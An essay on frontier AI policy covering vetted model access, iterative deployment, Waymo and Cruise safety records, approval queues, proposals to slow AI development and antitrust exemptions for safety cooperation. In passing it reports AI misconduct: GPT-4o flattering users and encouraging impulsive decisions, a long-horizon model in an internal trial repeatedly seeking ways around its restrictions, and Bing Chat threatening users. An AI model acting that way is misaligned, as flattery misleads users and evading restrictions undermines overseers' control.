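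The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued for careful disclosure but warned that discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also argued that trying to break cryptography makes it stronger. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells cryptography-based products, so she has some commercial interest in the field. But cryptographers have long improved their methods by attacking them, as Matt Blaze did with the Clipper chip in 1994.

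Anthropic's own research supports her. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature method designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The weakness did not affect any system in use, so people learned about it before they depended on HAWK. A pause could leave such faults in the methods that are supposed to replace today's encryption.

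The NSA's strongest argument is that replacing encryption is very slow. Some websites still accepted weak 1990s keys fifteen years after the government relaxed its export rules. Suppose replacement takes five years and a rival would need two years to discover a new attack independently. If the rival steals the attack now, people are exposed for five years, and a pause that prevents the theft reduces this to three. But if the rival would make the same discovery next month, the pause barely shortens the exposure and leaves defenders knowing less about what they must repair.

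The companies restricted access to the findings but left the research itself open, which is a narrower measure than a pause. This is probably the better choice if they can keep the findings secure and share them with the people who design replacements, some of whom work for neither the companies nor the NSA. The NSA might also benefit from weaknesses that others don't know about, because it reads foreign messages as well as protecting American ones.

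Outsiders can't check any of this yet, because neither the NSA nor the companies have published the evidence behind their positions. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The government could appoint a committee of cryptographers with security clearances, as the National Research Council did for its study of encryption in the 1990s. The committee could judge how soon others might make the same discoveries and publish its conclusion without describing the weaknesses.

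### Vetted access as a narrower limit

Under vetted access, a developer gives a powerful model only to users it has checked. This is the obvious way to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, began with 12 American technology and financial companies whose systems support critical infrastructure. About 40 more American software companies followed, and then came the longer lists of users that worried the NSA.

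Every organisation on the list is another place from which the model can leak. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of letting an attacker in. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 11% with 12 organisations and about 80% with 160. The suspected Chinese access to Mythos shows that officials take this danger seriously, though nobody has published proof that it happened. A developer can reduce the damage by keeping the model on its own computers, recording how people use it and cutting off anyone who misuses it, but it can't do this with an open-weight model.

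A short list of approved users leaves out many of the people who need help most. Large banks can pay for security staff, but volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone uses. Ferren called programmes like Glasswing a strong start, but worried that companies with shareholders would not keep paying for them. He wanted the government to fund access and to support tests of widely used open-source software. Nationality is also a poor way to choose users, because a foreign engineer may find a flaw in software that American hospitals run.

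Vetting also has to be fast enough for emergencies. Hugging Face could not have waited a week for permission while it investigated a break-in. Developers could approve incident-response teams in advance and give them a version of the model with looser filters, though this would not help a company that needs to keep its data on its own computers.

A developer that decides who may use a model can use that power to reward good customers or shut out rivals. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the criteria for admission and letting rejected applicants appeal. It could also require each organisation with access to report how many flaws it found and how long it took to repair them, without describing the flaws. Organisations that repaired nothing could then lose their places to others that would make repairs.

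## Do delays and limits on release make AI less safe?

Opponents of delays and limits on release argue that developers find many faults only when the public uses a model, that people die while life-saving technology is delayed, and that slowing careful developers lets careless ones, or China, take the lead.

### Faults found only in use

OpenAI releases a model, watches what goes wrong and uses the lessons in the next one, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI post from March 2025, says the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, because it expected a sudden leap to very powerful AI. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

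This is a good argument as long as each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, because a fault that escapes testing will then probably do limited damage. OpenAI accepts that this may not always hold, and says it may restrict some future models to trusted users or controlled settings. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, still thought the post made the company more inclined to release models unless it had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

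A month later, an update to ChatGPT tested the argument. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

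In one weekend, the public had exposed flattery that OpenAI's tests had missed. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had already tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. The trial relied on signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used to train the update, and this probably helped cause the flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the company had no test for flattery in its release process, so it released the update on the basis of users' ratings, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

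A larger trial of the same kind would have failed too, because people often like being flattered. A small trial in which reviewers checked for flattery would probably have caught the problem. If one conversation in 100 contained flattery, reviewers who read 500 would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one example. OpenAI could even have tested for it without users, by giving the model foolish plans and angry messages and grading its replies. Its staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company added such tests after the withdrawal.

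Wide release is better than a small trial for finding rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10 million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including it. But a developer can expand release in stages. In April 2025, 1% of ChatGPT's users was five million people, enough to reveal most of the common faults without exposing the other 99% to them.

OpenAI has since found serious faults by giving a model to a far smaller group of users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitored internal trial of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions, which earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behavior, and restored limited access with better monitoring. It presents this as support for iterative deployment, but it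 found the problem without releasing the model to the public. Internal trials can also hurt outsiders, as Hugging Face discovered in July, so they need secure test environments.

A developer that objects to a waiting period should have to say which faults it expects to find only after full release, and why the first 1% of users would not find them.

### Lives lost while people wait

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of a technology whose delay could cost lives, because crashes are common and human drivers provide a comparison.

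In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*n* rule for clean records, driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Proving that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take billions of miles.

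A regulator who demanded such proof before release would in practice ban the cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and David Groves, models the effect of releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves varied their assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. In the model, early release saved more lives in nearly every scenario, and in some it saved more than half a million over several decades.

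A simplified version shows why this result occurs. Suppose human taxi drivers in a large country cause 100 deaths a year. Driverless taxis that are 10% safer could replace them all now. Once on the road, the driverless taxis would become safer by ten percentage points a year, up to 90%. The regulator can release them now or wait until they are 50% safer.

| | Deaths over ten years |
|---|---|
| **Release now** | 460 |
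| **Wait, if the taxis improve half as fast in private testing** | 890 |
| **Wait, if they improve just as fast in private testing** | 560 |
| **Release now, but an early crash leads to a five-year ban after the first year** | 850 |

Waiting leads to 430 more deaths if the taxis learn much faster on public roads, but only 100 more if they learn as much from private testing. The argument that delay causes deaths therefore depends heavily on the claim that developers learn from release. The last row assumes that the taxis don't improve during the ban. A company that releases its taxis early and loses the public's trust can do almost as much harm as a regulator who waits too long.

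### Waymo's record

Driverless cars now have a safety record to compare with these forecasts. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes a September update from Waymo, the largest American driverless taxi company. Waymo reported that over more than 270 million miles through June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That works out at about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025.

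The distance is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo's cars were involved in fatal crashes over that distance. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other waiting cars, killing someone. The Waymo didn't cause that crash, but RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of fault. Waymo's evidence on injuries is therefore much stronger than its evidence on deaths.

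Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures through March 2026 show 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries, a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50.

A company's analysis of its own safety needs an outside check, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, has checked Waymo's. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, because human drivers don't report many minor scrapes. According to Carrier Management (2026), IIHS compared 64 Waymo crashes over about 50 million driverless miles with crashes over 222 billion miles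 of human driving. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The result varied by city. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was slightly higher. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complained that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. IIHS shares some of this concern and wants better federal reporting. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available.

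The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. If sober drivers in new cars have half as many injury crashes as average, Waymo's cars would have 64% fewer than those drivers, compared with 82% fewer than average. That would still be a large improvement, so delaying Waymo's city service would very probably cause injuries, at least if its passengers would otherwise have travelled by car.

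Waymo's city results don't show that every limit on its cars is harmful. On 11 November 2026 California barred its driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported that month in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. California restricted only freeway driving, where the problems had occurred, and left Waymo's half a million weekly city rides alone. The city results can't show whether the ban is a mistake. In an earlier edition of its data page, covering miles through December 2025, Waymo explains that it compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, which excludes freeways. To show that the ban leads to more deaths, Waymo would need a separate comparison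 for freeways.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, General Motors' rival to Waymo, made the same argument about saving lives. In the summer of 2023 it ran newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

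California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Officials said the company had not told them about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise said it had played them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. In 2024 it admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

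The claim that driverless cars save lives is too broad for a regulator to accept or reject, because each company's system has its own faults. California required each company to get its own permits, which the state grants in stages, so it could suspend Cruise and let Waymo continue. Waymo built its safety record under those permits, which is also evidence that a life-saving product can get through an approval process.

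### Why frontier models are different

Waymo's results don't transfer directly to frontier models, partly because model use has no standard unit comparable to miles driven. A driverless car does one job that people already do, and police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. A frontier model writes software, gives medical advice and answers questions about viruses. It could make one of these activities safer and another more dangerous, and a single rate would not show both effects.

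Cars and frontier models also differ in their worst outcomes. A car crash usually hurts a few people, and a regulator can suspend the fleet the next day, so RAND could assume that early mistakes would do limited harm and that later improvements would outweigh it. Suppose that releasing a frontier model three months early would save 1,000 lives through better medical research, but would also create a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that killed two million people. The expected loss would be 2,000 lives, so the regulator should wait. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 200 lives and the regulator should allow the release. Records of ordinary use could not show in time which of these two chances was the real one.

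People who want to misuse a model will also search for its weaknesses, whereas other road users are seldom trying to make a Waymo crash. A model's safety record can therefore get worse after release even if the model stays the same.

A developer that says delay will lead to deaths should have to name the use of the model that would prevent them. If that use is drug discovery, the regulator could give medical researchers access while tests continue. This narrow exemption would preserve most of the benefit without a public release.

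### The approval queue

In June, Amodei proposed compulsory testing that would cover only models above a set threshold of computing power (Ryan, 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). In August, David Sacks, the Trump adviser, attacked the idea as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). He also accused Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones.

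Kahn answered Sacks with examples from other industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, most people support licensing drivers, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These examples show that industries can survive regulation, but they are weak evidence on whether regulation slows an industry down. Restaurants aren't racing a foreign rival, and the American government built its nuclear weapons outside the licensing system for civilian reactors.

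Medicines are a closer comparison, because a drug has to wait for approval while patients go without it. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug makers fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency had to meet review deadlines. Review times fell by roughly half over the following decade. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000 through unsafe drugs. Sacks is therefore right that delays can kill people, but Congress sped up approval without abolishing it. Deadlines also have a downside, since Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

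How long AI models would wait for testing depends on how many need it and how many testers the agency has. If three models arrive each month and the agency can test only two, 12 will be waiting after a year, and a new arrival will wait six months. If the agency can test four a month, there will be almost no queue. A regulator can limit the number of models it tests by setting a high threshold, as Amodei proposed, and can charge developers enough to hire the testers.

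A fixed wait also reduces a country's lead only once. A company that releases a model every four months and has to wait one month for tests will still release one every four months, each a month later than before. It loses one month of its lead in total, provided that its engineers keep working on the next model. The government could let its own cyber defenders use a model during the wait. Kahn raises a similar idea, exempting models built for national security, but thinks it is probably unwise.

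Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability avoids queues and gives developers a reason to fix faults that no official has thought of. But it works poorly for catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage much larger than its own value.

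### Amodei's case for slowing down

By September the argument had moved from releasing models to building them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that the question in 2023, when people called for a pause, was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people in significant ways, so he thought studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can do both, and he called them a gold mine for research. He believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

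Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for slower progress. One was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI. METR later estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which supports this. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. People can check part of this forecast by testing new models' abilities before September 2027.

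His explanation of what changed is convincing when it comes to research, because nobody could have studied an attack like this with the models of 2023. But he also wrote that society needs more time to debate the technology, which was just as true in 2023.

Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable and proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this limit for itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a training run inside a company, which goes well beyond the approval system that Sacks attacked.

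Anthropic could benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. If every developer slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. A regulator should ask what evidence supports Amodei's argument, as it would with an objection from a company that wants fewer rules.

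### Would China take the lead?

Amodei and Sacks disagree less about China than their public quarrel suggests. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the argument that China would overtake a slower United States "absolutely correct". In his September essay, he accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He fears that China would use a lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

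This limit causes a problem for Amodei's own plan. He wants a year or two, but the estimates that Matthew Ferren cited put the leading Chinese models three to eight months behind. American companies could not slow down for that long on their own without falling behind, so the plan depends on slowing China too. Beijing has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

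Sacks's position also has a gap. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval system or relief from antitrust law. If slowing American AI development would give China the lead, a voluntary slowdown by two of the leading American companies should worry him too. He could answer that their American rivals would be free to continue, but their continued work would defeat the purpose of the slowdown.

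"Lead" also needs a definition. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that one country can have the best model while another has more robots or better cyber defences. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other can't defend against and lasts beyond the next release. Anthropic itself argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which a few weeks of testing would not remove.

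Governments could collect evidence on the main points of disagreement:

| What to measure | Result that would support slowing down | Result that would support Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| **The American lead in a particular ability, such as breaking into networks** | It is much longer than the proposed delay. | The delay would use up most of it. |
| **Chinese progress when American companies slow down** | It slows too. | It continues at the same speed. |
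| **Dangerous behaviour in independent tests before and after a slowdown** | It becomes much rarer. | It stays about the same. |

The first measurement is fairly easy to make. The UK's AI Security Institute could test each new Chinese open-weight model on the simulated networks it already uses to test American models, and record how many months after an American model the Chinese model reaches the same result.

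The second depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American models. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and work at half speed for a year, so they make six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers make 12 months' worth, the lead disappears. But if a third of Chinese progress comes from copying American advances, that third would also fall by half. Chinese developers would then make ten months' worth of progress, and the Americans would still be two months ahead.

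The third measurement would test Amodei's central claim, and OpenAI's pauses in training offer an opportunity for it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks while it added monitoring and more secure test environments. Parekh reports that it later paused training of its most capable models in September. An outside evaluator could run the same tests on OpenAI's models from before and after these pauses. One company's pauses can't show how a whole country should act, and some of any improvement might have happened without them. But if the later models misbehaved just as often, Amodei would have to explain why a longer delay would work better.

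## What should a regulator decide when the evidence is incomplete?

A regulator often has to answer a safety objection before anyone has finished an audit or a trial. Postponing the answer can be a mistake, because the rule stays in force in the meantime and people are less safe if the objection is true. But if the regulator loosens the rule over a false objection, people lose protection they needed.

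### When to loosen a rule

Let L1 be the harm people suffer if the regulator ignores a true objection, and L2 the harm they suffer if the regulator accepts a false one. If the regulator thinks the objection is true with probability *p*, keeping the rule has an expected cost of *p* × L1, and loosening it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × L2. Loosening is the better choice when

*p* > L2 ÷ (L1 + L2)

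Suppose L1 is 20 and L2 is 80, measured in the same unit. The threshold is then 0.80. In the earlier data-rule example, a company's claim raised the regulator's belief to 0.66 when an auditor was going to read the company's logs. Because 0.66 is below the threshold, the regulator should keep the rule even though it thinks the company is probably right.

Suppose a narrow exemption would provide the same safety benefit but cut L2 to 10. The threshold would fall to 0.33, and the regulator should grant the exemption. Without the auditor, the company's claim raised belief only to about 0.33, which is too close to the threshold to support a decision either way.

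Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a threshold of 0.5. That threshold is right only if accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, which is seldom the case with a safety rule.

A company can exploit the formula by exaggerating L1. If it persuades the regulator that the rule could cause a catastrophe with 2,000 units of harm, the threshold for full repeal drops from 0.80 to about 0.04, so the company needs almost no evidence that the catastrophe would happen. Supporters of a rule can do the same with L2. The regulator should ask for evidence of each harm's size as well as its likelihood, and try several values for both. It doesn't need exact figures if every plausible value leads to the same decision.

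### Waiting, testing and end dates

A test can be worth waiting for. Suppose the harms in this example are spread evenly over ten years, and an audit would take a year and give the right answer 90% of the time. The regulator starts with a belief of 0.66.

| What the regulator does | Expected loss over ten years |
|---|---|
| **Repeals the rule for good** | 27.2 |
| **Keeps the rule for good** | 13.2 |
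| **Keeps the rule during the audit, then decides whether to repeal it** | 5.0 |
| **Grants the narrow exemption for good** | 3.4 |
| **Keeps the rule during the audit, then decides whether to grant the exemption** | 2.8 |
| **Grants the exemption during the audit, then decides whether to continue it** | 1.8 |

The audit is very valuable if the regulator can only keep or repeal the rule. It is less valuable if the regulator can also grant a narrow exemption, because a mistake would be less serious. The best choice is to grant the exemption at once and run the audit while it is in force, unless the audit costs more than about 1.6 units.

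Waiting for the audit can become the better choice if the regulator can't undo the harm. Suppose all the harm from wrongly granting the exemption would happen on the first day, as it might if the exemption let a developer publish a dangerous model's parameters. Granting it at once would then lead to a loss of 3.4 units, while the loss from waiting would still be 2.8. But waiting can also do permanent damage, for example if attackers break into a hospital that a delayed tool would have protected.

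Like a sandbox waiver, the exemption should end soon after the results are due, unless the company has supplied data that justify renewing it.

Governments can also delay a new rule to learn more. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it well later. Delay is sensible only if governments use the time to hire testers and collect data, and if there is some warning before irreversible damage.

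### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policies. It proposes that researchers list the risks, measure how much AI adds to each one, list the possible policies, and plan which policies would suit which conditions. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047, saying that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

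Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence makes it harder for governments to get the evidence they need. Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. A government that waits for measurements will also neglect harms that are harder to measure.

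A good record can mislead too. The space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. By the formula for clean records, that is consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay regulation. They also point out that five of Bommasani's group, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had industry ties that the article did not disclose. The group should have disclosed those ties, but having them doesn't make its argument wrong.

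Bommasani's group has a good reply to the main criticism. It demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and it also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which would produce evidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this, but object that the group gave regulators no particular role in reporting or monitoring, and that its research goals are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. Casper and colleagues would start with rules that make companies document and disclose risks.

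The two sides are partly talking about different rules. If a reporting duty saves 5 units when a danger is real and wastes 1 when it isn't, the government should adopt it if the danger has more than a 17% chance of being real. If a ban saves 20 units when the danger is real and wastes 80 when it isn't, the government should wait until the chance is above 80%. A reporting duty therefore needs much less evidence than a ban, but it still needs some, because reports take engineers' time and are useless if nobody reads them.

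Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is not meaningful, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. They are right that any single figure would be a guess. But a regulator who keeps or drops a rule is still acting as if the probability were on one side of the threshold, so it is better to state that assumption openly and let others challenge it.

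Companies should have to meet whatever standard of evidence the regulator applies to others. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing regulation until they understand how much risk AI adds. An investor who takes that view should also want good evidence before accepting that a rule would make people less safe.

### What American competition law forbids

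The claim that competition law stops AI companies from coordinating on safety is a good test of these ideas, because the companies want a change in the law and much of the evidence is missing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the damage. But some agreements are illegal "per se", which means that companies can't defend them by showing they had good reasons. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that these include price-fixing and most agreements to limit output. If rival AI companies agreed not to build or release new models for six months, a court could easily treat this as an agreement to limit output.

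A concern for safety may not protect agreements to limit competition from antitrust law. An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

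A company that slows down on its own does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has made no agreement. Rivals can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because the Supreme Court's 1961 decision on the railroads' publicity campaign protects joint lobbying. If Congress passed such a law, obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

Exchanging technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. A 2015 law then protected companies that share it. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the 2015 law does not cover newer dangers, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. In late 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines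 on cooperation between competitors, and they have since asked the public for advice on new ones.

Even a friendly regulator can't promise a company that it won't be sued, because customers and state attorneys general can sue too. Customers who win get three times their losses.

### Who wants an exemption?

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" the cooperation. He described the waiver he wanted as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (a "moat" is business slang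 for whatever keeps competitors out) reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

On 15 September, three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI took a different position. Lehane said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the collaboration to the way airlines help one another with safety.

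OpenAI's statement is weaker evidence that companies don't need a waiver than it first appears, even though OpenAI would probably benefit from one. A company that is already cooperating can hardly say that its cooperation requires permission it doesn't have. Lehane was also talking about safety work in general, which may not include an agreement to slow down.

On the same day, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing companies stop competing.

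Ferguson is right about the danger, but he can infer little about motive from the combination of requests. A company that sincerely feared a race would also ask for both rules for everyone and permission to cooperate until the rules arrived. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, which is a better objection and applies even if Amodei is sincere.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs say that Amodei proposed the agreement in his essay, Altman accepted it, and Lehane confirmed it. They don't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI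 and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask openly what the law permits. Regulators should want companies to ask in public, because that gives everyone else a chance to object.

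### The Banks-Schiff bill

In July, before Amodei's essay, senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an exemption. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese theft of American technology, but the text, U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. It lists six kinds of risk, including biological weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. To address these risks, it would protect companies that exchange information and assistance, or that agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. An earlier House proposal, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, also covered both activities.

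The bill puts the burden of proof on the companies. If somebody sues them, they must show that they acted in good faith and that reducing the listed risks was essentially their only purpose. Before delaying anything together, they must also tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and what they plan to restrict.

These safeguards mostly test whether the companies are sincere. The companies don't have to prove that the delay would make anyone safer. The government can stop an agreement between sincere companies only by showing that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. A delay that cost customers billions of dollars and reduced the risk very slightly would pass, because the bill doesn't weigh the gain in safety against the loss of competition.

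The bill has other gaps. Companies must notify the Justice Department of a delay, but they can begin it without approval. The notices stay secret, so customers and independent researchers can't challenge the reasons in them. The exemption has no end date. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) lists price-fixing, market division and boycotts among the things that stay illegal, but the clause that keeps them illegal applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. Companies that fixed prices openly would still fail the test of purpose. But a joint delay limits what customers can buy, and a court might struggle to separate its commercial purpose from its safety purpose.

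Congress may not pass the bill soon. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal reported that the chances of any AI proposal passing before 2027 were slim.

### Does the law stop companies from sharing warnings?

The objection may fail the first condition, because the law probably allows AI companies to warn one another about attacks, and they already do this to some extent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

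But fear of antitrust law can keep companies from doing something legal. The best evidence is testimony from the forum's director, Chris Meserole, about "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. According to Just Security, Meserole said the forum's members "have not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns.

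Meserole works for the companies' forum, and the article says that its writers' organisation advised the senators on the bill. The article also admits that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. An auditor could estimate the effect of antitrust law by asking each company how often its engineers had wanted to contact a rival about a danger in the past two years, and how often lawyers had refused because of antitrust law. Suppose engineers asked 200 times, and lawyers refused 40 requests, 30 to protect trade secrets and ten because of antitrust law. An exemption would then allow at most ten more of the 200 contacts, or 5%. Companies could keep their lawyers' advice confidential, but one that wants an exemption has a good reason to share at least the totals.

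Sharing warnings very probably reduces harm, as the second condition requires. The signs of an attack may be scattered across several companies, so a group of accounts may look suspicious only when the companies combine what they know. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks sharing warnings would stop.

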